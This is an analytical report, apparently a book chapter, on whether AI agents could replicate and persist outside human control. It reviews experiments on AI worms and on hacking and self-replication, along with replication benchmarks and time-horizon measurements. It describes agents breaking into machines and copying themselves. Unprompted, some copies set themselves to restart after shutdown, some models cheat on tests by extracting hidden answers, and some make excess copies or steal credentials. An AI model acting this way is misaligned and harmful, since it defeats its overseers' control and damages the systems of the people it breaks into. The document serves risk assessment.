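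If a better model cost a dollar an hour, the agent earning $1.70 a day could pay for only about an hour and forty minutes of daily use. That could be enough if it kept the model for difficult steps. An agent that used the better model all day would need to earn $24 a day for the model alone, before paying for hosting, tools or failed attempts.

TechRadar also mentions that an API-based replicator could steal people's credentials for commercial AI services. The agent would save money because the account holder would be billed, but it would also be removed more often. The account holder has good reason to cancel access as soon as the charges appear, and the provider has records of what the account was used for.

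### Trials of agents in business

Some tests measure parts of this ability, such as RepliBench, which includes tasks on obtaining resources. When the AI Security Institute ran it on five leading models, these succeeded at many individual components, but the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Newer models have long since surpassed those five. Even a perfect score on such tasks would not show that an agent could consistently earn more than it spends.

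Running a business tests more directly whether an agent can pay its own costs. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude managed a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month. The shop had advantages that a wild agent would lack, such as an owner who wanted it to succeed and customers who worked in the same building. Even a model that ran the shop at a profit would pay its way only if the profit covered the cost of its inference.

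Vending-Bench, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, is easier to repeat. A model runs an imaginary vending-machine business for many simulated days, ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. Its score is the money it has at the end. This makes the simulation useful for comparing how well models stick to a plan and keep track of their cash.

Such a score isn't enough to show that an agent could cover its own costs. A model can get through a simulated day in much less than a day of real time, so its inference bill has to be calculated from the tokens it used, not from the number of simulated days. The simulation also provides customers, suppliers and a bank account, which an agent in the wild would have to find itself and keep after someone asked who was behind the business.

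The blogging agent that Qu and colleagues cite is still the only one whose real earnings can be compared with a running cost. Subtracting another model's inference costs from those earnings leaves $32 a week, or about $4.60 a day. If a working copy cost $60, the price invented for the earlier model, an agent with no other expenses would need 13 days to save for one successor. Hosting fees alone could use up most of the $4.60, and no single agent is known to have made even this much.

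## Experiments with agents that copy themselves across networks

An agent doesn't need income if it can break into computers and copy itself onto them. In 2026, two groups of researchers let agents try this on purpose-built networks and tracked the copies from machine to machine.

Guan and colleagues ran the larger experiment. They connected 33 virtual machines (simulated computers) to imitate a company network with Linux and Windows servers and devices such as a printer and a camera. Every machine had at least one weakness of a kind found in real companies, such as outdated software, a careless setting or a reused password, and none ran defensive software. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy of their worm without a map of the network and left it alone for seven days.

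On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and had working copies on 20.4. It copied itself for about five generations in a typical run, and for seven in two runs. The worm used an openly available model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

In each attack, the worm had to find a machine's weakness, exploit it to gain full control and then install a copy of itself. It succeeded 82 percent of the time at the first stage, 44 percent at the second and 88 percent at the third.

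The third figure is high in large part because of ordinary programming. The model made so many mistakes when it installed copies unaided that Guan and colleagues wrote fixed tools for the routine steps, leaving the model to deal with whatever went wrong. At the second stage, the model had to write its own attack code, and in about two thirds of the failures it chose a suitable approach but wrote code that didn't work. So the worm was most reliable at the stage where fixed code handled most of the steps, much like the hybrid agents described earlier.

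### Success per attempt and success per machine

In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark multiplied the success rates for the attack's three stages, about 80, 53 and 88 percent, and calculated that about 37 percent of attempts would succeed completely. Copies of the worm still reached 62 percent of the machines on the network, which was possible because the worm could attack a machine again after failing.

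Clark's figure is somewhat too high for an average attempt. The worm study's exploitation rates of 52 and 55 percent for two classes of weakness are averages over machines, so a machine that was exploited at the first attempt in every run counts as much as one that withstood 50 attacks. Counting every attempt equally gives the 44 percent above, and multiplying the success rates of the three stages then gives about 32 percent.

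Guan and colleagues describe the 44 percent as a rate over all attempts, but their results for individual machines fit better if it covers only the attempts that had already found the weakness. Those results list 996 attempts, of which 337, or 34 percent, ended in full control. If 82 percent of attempts found the weakness and 44 percent of those ended in full control, the overall rate would be 36 percent, which is close to the observed 34 percent.

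The same counts account for the 62 percent. A machine can be exploited only once in a run, so the share of machines exploited equals the average number of attempts per machine times the success rate per attempt. Excluding ten cases in which a set-up error made a machine impossible to exploit, each machine received an average of 2.05 attempts per run. With a 34 percent success rate per attempt, about 69 percent of the machines should be exploited. Copying works on 88 percent of those, which gives 61 percent.

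The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of weaknesses the worm had identified. Dividing by all 33 machines gives 70 percent.

### Machines that kept resisting

Results vary much more between machines than they would if every attempt had an independent 37 percent chance of success. At that rate, three attempts would take over a machine 75 percent of the time and ten attempts 99 percent, so a worm that kept retrying would end up with nearly the whole network.

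| Machines | Attempts | Attempts per machine per run | Success rate | Taken over by the end of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10 | 183 | 1.2 | 77% | 94% |
| Middle 17 | 503 | 2.1 | 35% | 72% |
| Hardest 6 | 310 | 3.4 | 6% | 21% |

Almost a third of all attempts targeted the six hardest machines, and 19 of these succeeded. If those machines had been as easy as the average machine, the same number of attempts would have captured them about 76 percent of the time. Sorting machines by their results exaggerates the differences a little, but chance can't explain them. One machine was captured once in 54 attempts. At a success rate of 34 percent, the odds of a result that poor are less than one in a hundred million.

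Longer runs would help the worm only slowly against the hardest machines. At a 6 percent success rate per attempt, it needs about 11 attempts for an even chance of breaking into one of them, which would take more than three weeks at the pace of these runs. For the two hardest, which it broke into twice in 103 attempts, it needs about 35 attempts, or ten weeks. The copies might succeed sooner if they ran out of easier targets and concentrated on the rest.

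Guan and colleagues argue that retries work because each copy reasons afresh about a target and may try something the others missed. But all the copies run the same model, so they also share its weaknesses. Five of the six hardest machines ran web applications whose structure the model often misread, and the sixth ran Windows, which it handled poorly. (The easiest machine of all was also running a web application, so the type of target doesn't explain everything.)

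Attempts also affected one another. Copies shared the passwords they found, and several machines could be entered only with a password from elsewhere on the network, so one success could make the next more likely. In other cases an attempt failed because the target had stopped responding, probably after an earlier copy's failed attack had damaged it.

A few machines that can't be broken into matter less to a population that only has to survive than to a worm trying to take a whole network. In the earlier model, they mostly lower *f*, the share of machines the agent can take, and a population on the internet could try other machines. It would still lose time on the secure ones unless it gave up early. The worm's retries therefore support part of the claim that fragile individuals can form a resilient population. About two in three of its attempts failed, but it still reached most of a vulnerable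 network within a week.

### New weaknesses and a missing comparison

Three of the machines had weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines (61 percent), well above its overall rate. This is the study's most direct evidence that an agent could survive a patch, since new weaknesses would keep replacing patched ones.

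However, the agent had help from software that could look up published descriptions of weaknesses and, for two of the three machines, from a document containing public instructions. An unsupervised population would have to keep finding such documents itself, which the experiment could not test because its network was sealed.

Guan and colleagues did not release a fixed worm on the same network, so it is unknown how much adaptability helped. The network also suited an adaptive worm unusually well. Most of its 33 machines had different weaknesses, so a fixed worm with a single method of entry might have infected only one or two. On real networks many machines share a weakness, which is how WannaCry spread so far. A fixed worm with many methods of entry would have been a fairer comparison.

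When counting copies, the researchers didn't trust the worm's logs alone, because it could rewrite its own code. They also checked each machine independently for a running copy. Such checks are worthwhile, since the AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

The paper had not been peer reviewed when Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* covered it. David Lie of the University of Toronto, who was not directly involved in the study but gave the researchers feedback, told the magazine it was a "wake-up call" and that the worm "can learn". The worm's copies did pass on what they had found, although their weights never changed. The researchers have withheld the code and the model's name to prevent misuse, so for now other groups can't easily repeat the experiment.

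### A population that nobody removes

Resilience normally includes recovering from losses. The 15 runs had no defenders to cause losses, so even a population that spread very slowly would have grown.

The speed of the spread roughly indicates what rate of removal the worm could have survived. Guan and colleagues say that it reached half the network in about five days. If the number of copies rose in a straight line to that point and then to 20.4 on the seventh day, the copies ran for a combined 80 days or so and produced about 20 new ones. That is about 0.25 new copies per day of running, compared with 0.11 for the agent in the earlier worked example.

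A copy would therefore have to last about four days on average for the population to replace its losses. Mozi's infections lasted 49 hours, which would be too short, but many of Conficker's lasted longer than four days. However, every machine in the experiment was vulnerable. If only one in ten were, and the worm spent as long on each hardened machine as on a vulnerable one, a copy would have to last about 40 days.

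Guan and colleagues describe the early growth as linear, which is slower than the exponential growth expected if every copy spread at a steady rate. Each copy must therefore have spread more slowly as the population grew. The network was small, and the copies took the easiest targets first. Computing was also limited to about ten simultaneous model requests per run, however many copies were waiting. No one has tested whether the population would have spread faster with computing it had captured itself.

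The source of that computing also complicates the claim that the worm has no single point of failure. To run 15 experiments in parallel, the researchers placed the model on 30 GPUs outside the test network. Each copy sent its requests to the copy that had created it, and so on back to the first machine, which forwarded them to the model. Removing the first machine would apparently have stopped every copy, and removing any other would have cut off the copies descended from it. The worm's design allows copies to switch to another captured machine when one disappears, but the researchers did not test this in the main runs.

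A separate experiment tested whether the worm could set up the model on captured hardware. Starting with full control of a machine with a GPU, it succeeded in 69 percent of 32 attempts, compared with 94 percent for installing an ordinary copy that relies on a model elsewhere. The main network had five machines that stood in for GPU hosts, and the worm typically took about four of them. At a 69 percent success rate, about three of those would run the model. A population of 20 copies would then depend on those three machines, and defenders who found and shut them down would disable the other copies too.

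One accident comes closer to a test of recovery. The researchers had mistakenly left a file of administrator passwords in the worm's code. In one run, a copy found the file and shared the passwords with the other copies, and the worm then spread very quickly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped all the copies except one they had missed. That copy still had the passwords and started a second wave.

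Guan and colleagues excluded this run from their results. It still shows that a population can recover from a single survivor if the openings it used are still there. But this recovery needed little adaptability, because a fixed worm with the same passwords could probably have recovered too. Changing the passwords would have made recovery much harder for both the agents and the worm.

Two other runs offer better evidence that adaptability could lower the removal rate. In each, a copy set up its host to restart it after a shutdown, although the researchers had not asked for this. The researchers removed these setups when they found them, so the runs don't show how much longer the copies would have lasted.

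### Palisade's copying experiment

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) made breaking in easier and copying harder in their Palisade Research study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each of the ten models tested had to enter a single machine through a web application with one simple weakness. The instructions gave the machine's address, and the application contained its login details. The agent then had to transfer a model of up to about 119 gigabytes, along with its software and instructions, and get it running. An attempt succeeded if the copied model answered a test request.

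| Model | Successes, excluding refusals | Rate | Rate with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
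| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The Claude models rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months because they got better at moving a large model to another machine and making it work there. A weight-based replicator needs this ability as much as it needs hacking skill. Better hacking doesn't explain the rise, since Opus 4 had already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36.

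Agents in the two studies failed at different steps because they had help with different parts of the job. Guan and colleagues' worm had ready-made tools for copying but faced varied targets, and it mostly failed at breaking in. Most of Palisade's models broke in with little trouble and mostly failed at copying. A replicator without either kind of help would face both problems. If it broke in as often as the worm did (34 percent of attempts) and then installed its model as often as Qwen3.6-27B did once it had control (57 percent), it would succeed about 19 percent of the time.

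The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves. Qwen would then carry out the next attack, and its success rate against the same target was 19 percent. The 81 percent rate therefore applies only to the first generation. GLM-5.2 also installed a model weaker than itself in Anthropic's eight-machine test.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves in turn. They saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and used them to attack further machines with different weaknesses. The success rate was 19 percent at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. With one attempt at each step, all three would succeed only about once in 900 tries. The targets changed between steps, so the decline doesn't prove that the copies were getting worse. The copies broke in more often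 than the original had, but then mostly failed during copying.

In their best-known demonstration, Air and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B and virtual machines rented from three companies. They started the model in Canada with a single instruction, and it copied itself to the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it. At the 33 percent success rate measured for a single step, three successes in a row would happen about 4 percent of the time, so one completed chain proves that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it would.

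Low success rates would matter little if such targets were plentiful. An agent that succeeds in 6 to 19 percent of attempts needs about 5 to 16 attempts to replace itself. Air and colleagues say that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failures take as long as successes, a copy would have to survive for about 3 to 16 hours to replace itself, which is less time than the average Mozi infection lasts.

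On the internet, the copy would first have to find a machine with a suitable GPU that it could break into. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They did not test it, because they gave each copy in the chain its next target. If a copy takes a week to find each suitable machine, it gains almost nothing from completing the takeover in an hour.

### The objections and Palisade's answers

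Jeff Watkins told Live Science that the agents had performed "a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". The targets were also much easier than real ones. Air and colleagues concede that real web applications rarely store the login details for the machine they run on, and that real companies have several layers of defence. They reply that the study is mainly about what happens after a break-in, and that other research shows open models getting better at hacking.

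This defence is reasonable, but the combined success rate on realistic targets remains unmeasured. Earlier work had shown that copying alone was possible. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter model replicated itself in 70 percent of trials when it had direct access to the target. The worm study suggests that a large share of those successes would be lost if the model first had to break into a realistic target, at least for models that fit on one GPU.

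Critics also point out that the researchers told the agents to replicate. Air and colleagues reply that they set out to measure whether agents can copy themselves, and that whether agents would try is a separate question. They cite another experiment from 2025, in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure after getting access to a group of machines.

Refusals are a related weakness that is not visible in the headline rates. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62 percent of the time at the first step and 78 percent at the third, so only 6 of 421 third-step runs produced a working copy. A lineage whose members usually refuse to continue would soon die out. Air and colleagues argue that this protection is fragile, because the refusals were inconsistent and anyone with the weights can retrain an open model to remove them. Refusals would therefore be a poor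 defence against deliberate releases, though they might stop some accidental ones.

Air and colleagues agree with the sceptics that such large transfers are visible, but say that companies with suitable hardware routinely move large models. The copies were also set up differently from one another, so a single description of them would be less useful to defenders. Air and colleagues also note that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

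Ten days would be ample time for copies in either population to replicate. At the worm's rate of 0.25 new copies a day, each copy would make two or three more. But ten days is the median for many kinds of intrusion, presumably including those by people who took care to stay hidden. The owner of an expensive GPU would probably notice sooner, so ten days is likely an overestimate for these agents. Neither study measured how long a copy would last once somebody was looking for it.

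### RepliBench and later official tests

Before these experiments, researchers mostly tested the parts of replication one at a time, as the AI Security Institute did in 2025 with *RepliBench*. It contains 20 families of tasks, from renting a server to building a network of copies that can each create another. The best of the seven models tested scored above 50 percent on 15 families, and on 9 when given the hardest versions.

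AISI reported those scores as pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on only 7 percent of attempts has a pass@10 of about 52 percent if the attempts are independent. This is a sensible way to detect an ability that is just emerging, but a population can rely on ten attempts only if failed attempts do no lasting harm. A failed identity check can get an account closed, for example, and the models failed those checks completely.

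AISI tested newer models in the third quarter of 2025. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the top five were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. Keeping access most directly lowers the removal rate, so the models were weak at one of the abilities a lasting population would need most.

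AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The 60 percent covers simplified tasks in controlled surroundings, so it can't be used as *s* in the reproduction number. Palisade's results suggest that such figures go out of date quickly, since Opus 4.6 appeared only two months after the report and was five times as successful as the model before it.

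As of late October 2026, the AI Security Institute's blog listed no newer results on replication. AI developers also have less of a formal reason to publish their own. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

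## How errors build up over long runs and many copies

Palisade's chain of copies took less than three hours, and the longest runs in the worm experiment lasted a week. To outlast a botnet, a wild population would have to keep working for months or years. Errors could build up within each copy as it carried out many tasks in a row, and across generations as each inherited what the last one left behind.

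### What a time horizon measures

The time horizon is the best-known measure of how well agents perform on longer tasks. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on a set of software tasks, gave agents the same tasks, and drew a curve for each model showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is always shorter.

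The 50 percent horizons have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about one working week of human work, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal, who relies partly on another outlet's report, adds that no model met the standard on work that needs judgement.

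The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks in its suite are that long. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

Cheating can distort the figures even more. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited flaws in the tests and extracted hidden answers. Its horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counts the runs with cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR trusts neither figure.

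The habit of passing checks without doing the task could hurt a wild population. An unsupervised agent has to check for itself whether a new copy works. If it finds a way to cheat that check, it will leave behind copies that look finished but can't replicate.

### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counting in the minutes a human would need. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

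success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's 50 percent horizon. The success rate halves each time the task gets longer by *h*. If a day's work is one horizon long, the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work and a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model would make sense if a long task were a series of steps and a failure at any one of them ruined the whole task. It also predicts that an agent will succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its 50 percent horizon, 90 percent of the time on tasks about a seventh as long as that horizon, and 99 percent of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

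Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit this prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes. Ord's model would put the 80 percent horizon at 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. On 27-minute tasks, the model predicts 94 percent success and the fitted curve gives 80 percent, so Opus 4.5 failed at short tasks far more often than its success at long ones would suggest.

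Some of the gap may be noise. METR's confidence interval for the 289-minute horizon started at 109 minutes, and a horizon that short would imply an 80 percent horizon of 35 minutes, close to the measured 27. These figures also come from an older set of 170 tasks, only 14 of which took people eight hours or more. METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that took eight hours or more.

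The 27 minutes also fall in a range where horizons are hard to estimate precisely. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI models and found almost no increase in difficulty between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Within that range, a small change in a model's success rate can therefore move its 80 percent horizon by many minutes.

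But noise in one model's results can't explain a pattern across all of them. Kwa and colleagues had already found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts they would be about three times shorter. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve has an extra parameter, *k*, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for humans.

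With a *k* of 0.6, the predicted 80 percent horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Matching the measurement would take a *k* of about 0.48. Ord had therefore expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k*, and was puzzled when its fitted value was close to those of other models.

The choice of curve matters most when work must be very reliable. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes, a constant failure rate gives a 99 percent horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. Ord considers such figures deeply uncertain, because the Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well but give 99 percent horizons that differ twentyfold.

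### Whether a long run gets safer

If agents become less likely to fail the longer they run, frequent replication would hurt a population, because each new copy would start in the riskiest phase. The copies that had run longest would be the most dependable. If errors instead build up during a run, older copies would fail more often, and restarting them might help.

Hamilton's curves seem to show a falling failure rate, but they may only reflect differences between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 90 percent chance of failure in each hour of human work, and half are easy, with a 10 percent chance. An agent would succeed at 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks. The risk would appear to drop from 50 percent in the first hour to 18 percent in the second, even though it stays constant within each task, because the agent would already have failed most of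 the hard tasks in the first hour.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton used can't rule it out, however much data goes into them. These curves are compatible even with a risk that rises during each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. In the example above, two attempts at the same one-hour task would both succeed 41 percent of the time, which is also the success rate for a single two-hour task. The two rates match whenever the risk stays constant within each task, even if it differs between tasks. If the risk falls during each task, double successes should be less common than success on a two-hour task, and if it rises, they should be more common.

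Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. There were signs of a rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's older data and, at first, for nine of the ten strongest in the newer data. The newer result disappeared when Zhao analysed tasks with measured human times separately from tasks with estimated ones.

These findings are provisional. The preprint has a single author, who reports using AI assistants for much of the mathematics and checking their work. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If long tasks are disproportionately hard from the start, the data would look the same as if errors had built up. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths and planting errors partway through, to see whether they recover.

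Newer models do seem to recover better. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, although the agents still struggled in messier settings. People may recover better than the agents in that study. Humans in the data succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. At a constant failure rate, their success would fall to about 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 percent. Ord points out that mixing people of different ability could also produce this result, much like the mixture of tasks above.

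The evidence weighs against assuming that an agent that has run well for a week is past its riskiest period, though it doesn't settle whether old copies in a wild population are more dependable than new ones.

### Why lasting a year doesn't take a year-long horizon

According to METR, a 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent running on the television boxes in Anthropic's experiment would be far slower than that, but the task would be just as difficult.

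METR also distinguishes between a long task and a short one repeated many times, so it counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Replication is closer to a repeated short task than to a single task lasting months, because each takeover is largely a new job and a copy that fails can usually try somewhere else. The length of one takeover therefore matters most.

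The agent in the earlier worked example needs a success rate of between 17 and 80 percent to break even, depending on what defenders do. The table uses Ord's original model to give a rough estimate of the longest takeover, in human time, that an agent with a 289-minute horizon could complete often enough to break even.

| Conditions | Break-even success rate | Longest takeover |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, agent unnoticed | 17% | 12.5 hours |
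| After the patch | 20% | 11 hours |
| Traffic gets the agent noticed | 67% | 2.8 hours |
| After the patch, and noticed | 80% | 1.6 hours |

When removal is slow, the agent can survive even if each takeover takes more than twice as long as its time horizon. When removal is faster, takeovers have to be short, and the last figure is probably too high, since Opus 4.5 succeeded 80 percent of the time only on 27-minute tasks. METR's tasks are also tidier than work on a real network. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR notes that agents do worse on messier work.

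Retries help less than the average success rate suggests. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited retries would therefore raise the share of solved tasks only from about half to about two thirds.

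GPT-5 is not unusual in this respect. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent. Guan and colleagues' worm also tended to fail repeatedly on its hardest targets, so a population would usually do better to try a different kind of host.

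The same consistency helps an agent once it finds a kind of host it can take over. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría, who measured the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. If attempts were independent and the failure rate constant, this length would be four times shorter than the length at which the model has an even chance of succeeding once. It was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. An agent that has succeeded at a task once is therefore more likely than average to succeed at it again, so a lineage could continue for many generations on one common type of device.

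Keeping a copy running takes more reliability, because some jobs have to succeed every time. Suppose each copy must complete one maintenance job a day, such as restoring a connection, and a failure ends the copy. If 99 percent of these jobs succeed, the removal rate in the worked example rises from 5 to 6 percent a day and the reproduction number falls from 2.2 to about 1.9. If only 90 percent succeed, the removal rate rises to 15 percent and the reproduction number falls to about 0.7, so the population dies out.

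Under Ord's original model, an agent with Opus 4.5's horizon would succeed 90 percent of the time only on jobs that take a person less than 44 minutes. A Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6 lowers that limit to about 13 minutes. Routine maintenance may well be easier than that, and fixed code could do much of it. But these limits show why an agent that is good at difficult break-ins could still die out because it fails at small daily jobs.

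### What drifts from copy to copy

Computers copy files exactly. Comparing a file's checksum before and after a transfer reveals almost any damage, and the sender can then send the file again. Model weights and program code can therefore pass through a thousand generations unchanged, as Mozi's old code did. But an agent passes on what it has learned through its instructions, notes and tools, and these can change if each copy rewrites them for its successors.

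Biologists have a theory of how much copying error a lineage can tolerate. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen considered molecules that copy themselves one unit at a time, with some chance of error at each unit. The best version of the molecule persists only if

q^L × σ > 1

where *q* is the chance of copying each unit correctly, *L* is the number of units, and *σ* is how many times faster the best version multiplies than its mutants. The point at which this condition fails is called the error threshold. With 1,000 units and 99.9 percent accuracy, about 37 percent of copies are perfect, so the best version must multiply more than 2.7 times as fast as the others. If it multiplies only twice as fast, it can have no more than about 690 units before errors swamp it.

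The threshold puts no practical limit on weights or fixed code, because *q* is almost exactly 1. It could matter for text that a model rewrites. Most wording changes are harmless, so the units would be essential instructions rather than letters. With 20 such instructions and a 98 percent chance of preserving each, about two thirds of copies would keep the whole set. To persist, the intact version would need to multiply about 1.5 times as fast as the damaged ones.

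The analogy has limits. Eigen assumed random errors, whereas an agent may notice that an instruction makes no sense and repair it. Crossing the threshold also doesn't necessarily cause extinction. The population loses its best version, but the damaged copies can carry on as long as their reproduction number stays above 1.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first released as *ClawWorm*, measured what happens to instructions that agents pass on. In an isolated test network, the researchers started 90 chains in which a set of harmful instructions spread from one agent to the next for up to five hops. Each agent already had its own model, so only the instructions moved. In 30 chains, a model wrote the instructions out again at every hop. The other 60 used fixed files, which agents shared in two ways.

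| How the instructions spread | Success per hop | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|
| A model rewrote them each time | 74% | 3.0 hops |
| Fixed file, first method | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| Fixed file, second method | 96% | 4.8 hops |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to a gradual loss of meaning, as the rewritten instructions became vaguer and less forceful. Their single-step tests support this. When the instructions had to spread only once, the rewritten version worked in 96 percent of trials on the study's default model, compared with 66 and 91 percent for the two file methods. But it was the least successful method when the text had to pass through several agents. The comparison is imperfect because the single-step tests also required the instructions to trigger a further action.

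The averages don't show whether each hop was harder than the last. Chains averaged 3.0 hops, but a steady success rate of 74 percent would give about 2.2. The difference more likely arose because Zhang and colleagues counted the starting infection as a hop than because most failures came late, since the fixed files, which can't lose meaning, also produced longer chains than their success rates imply.

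A one-time loss and a repeated loss have very different effects over many generations. If rewriting cut the success rate by 26 percent only once, the agent in the worked example would still have a reproduction number of about 1.6. If each generation instead kept only 90 percent of the previous generation's success rate, the reproduction number would fall below 1 by the eighth generation, and the population would shrink from then on. Chains of five hops are too short to rule out either pattern.

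Selection would work against the decline, since copies with intact instructions would leave more descendants. Inherited text can also improve, as the notes in Anthropic's experiment did. Those notes may have improved because an agent installing a model can see whether the installation worked, and so can tell good notes from bad ones. The agents in the *AgentWorm* chains had no comparable way to tell that an instruction had become too vague.

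A lineage of agents can damage any part of itself that it can improve. An agent can avoid drift by passing on its original files unchanged, but its descendants then start without anything it learned. In that respect, they are no more adaptable than copies of a worm whose code never changes.

### Too many copies

An agent can also go wrong by copying itself too often. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models in situations where making copies was reasonable. In one, each agent looked after an online service that ran on copies of the agent. When traffic rose, the agent could start more copies on machines it had permission to use, and two extra copies were enough to handle the increase. Each model had ten trials.

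| Model | Trials with too many copies | Copies made in ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38 |
| o4-mini | 60% | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 80% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 66 |

Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly two copies every time, while Qwen2.5-72B made more than six on average. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one trial, but its total implies that it made at least 20 in that trial. An average can hide a rare, extreme failure like this, and one such failure might expose a population that had otherwise gone unnoticed.

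Across the study, more than half of the models showed a marked tendency to make too many copies. The Qwen3 models did so less often when they reasoned before acting, though the difference was two trials out of ten. When the instructions forbade using the machines' resources, o4-mini stopped making excess copies, but Qwen3-32B without reasoning still made them in 70 percent of trials.

The test shows that many models are bad at determining how many copies are enough. It doesn't show that the agents would escape or spread to other people's computers, because they had permission to make copies. All the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

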